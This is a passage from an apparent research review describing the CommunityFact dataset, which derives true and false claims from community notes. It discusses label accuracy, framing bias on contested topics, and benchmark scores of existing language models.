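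Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *CommunityFact*, addressed the shortage of accurate examples by having a language model break 11,545 pairs of posts and helpful notes into separate claims. A claim from the post that the note refuted became a false example, and a claim that the note supported became a true one. This produced 9,970 true claims and 6,022 false ones in five languages. Many of the true claims are corrections, so a classifier might learn to recognise how corrections are phrased rather than whether a claim is true.

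When the researchers' team checked a sample of the claims, their judgement matched the labels 90.3% of the time. If the remaining 9.7% were random errors, a developer would need only about 1.5 times as many examples as with perfect labels. But some mismatches concerned contested questions, such as the status of Kashmir, where the note used one side's framing and a classifier could learn it as fact.

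Singh and colleagues set aside 12,414 claims for training but tested only existing language models and trained none on the claims. The best, Grok-4.3, had a macro F1 of 71.6 out of 100 when it could reason but not search, and 83.8 when it could search the web. Many of the labels evidently depend on evidence outside the claim, which a classifier trained on the text alone would not have. None of these projects trained a classifier on notes and tested it against professional verdicts on new posts, so they can't show whether notes would make better training data than the fact-checks that many notes cite.
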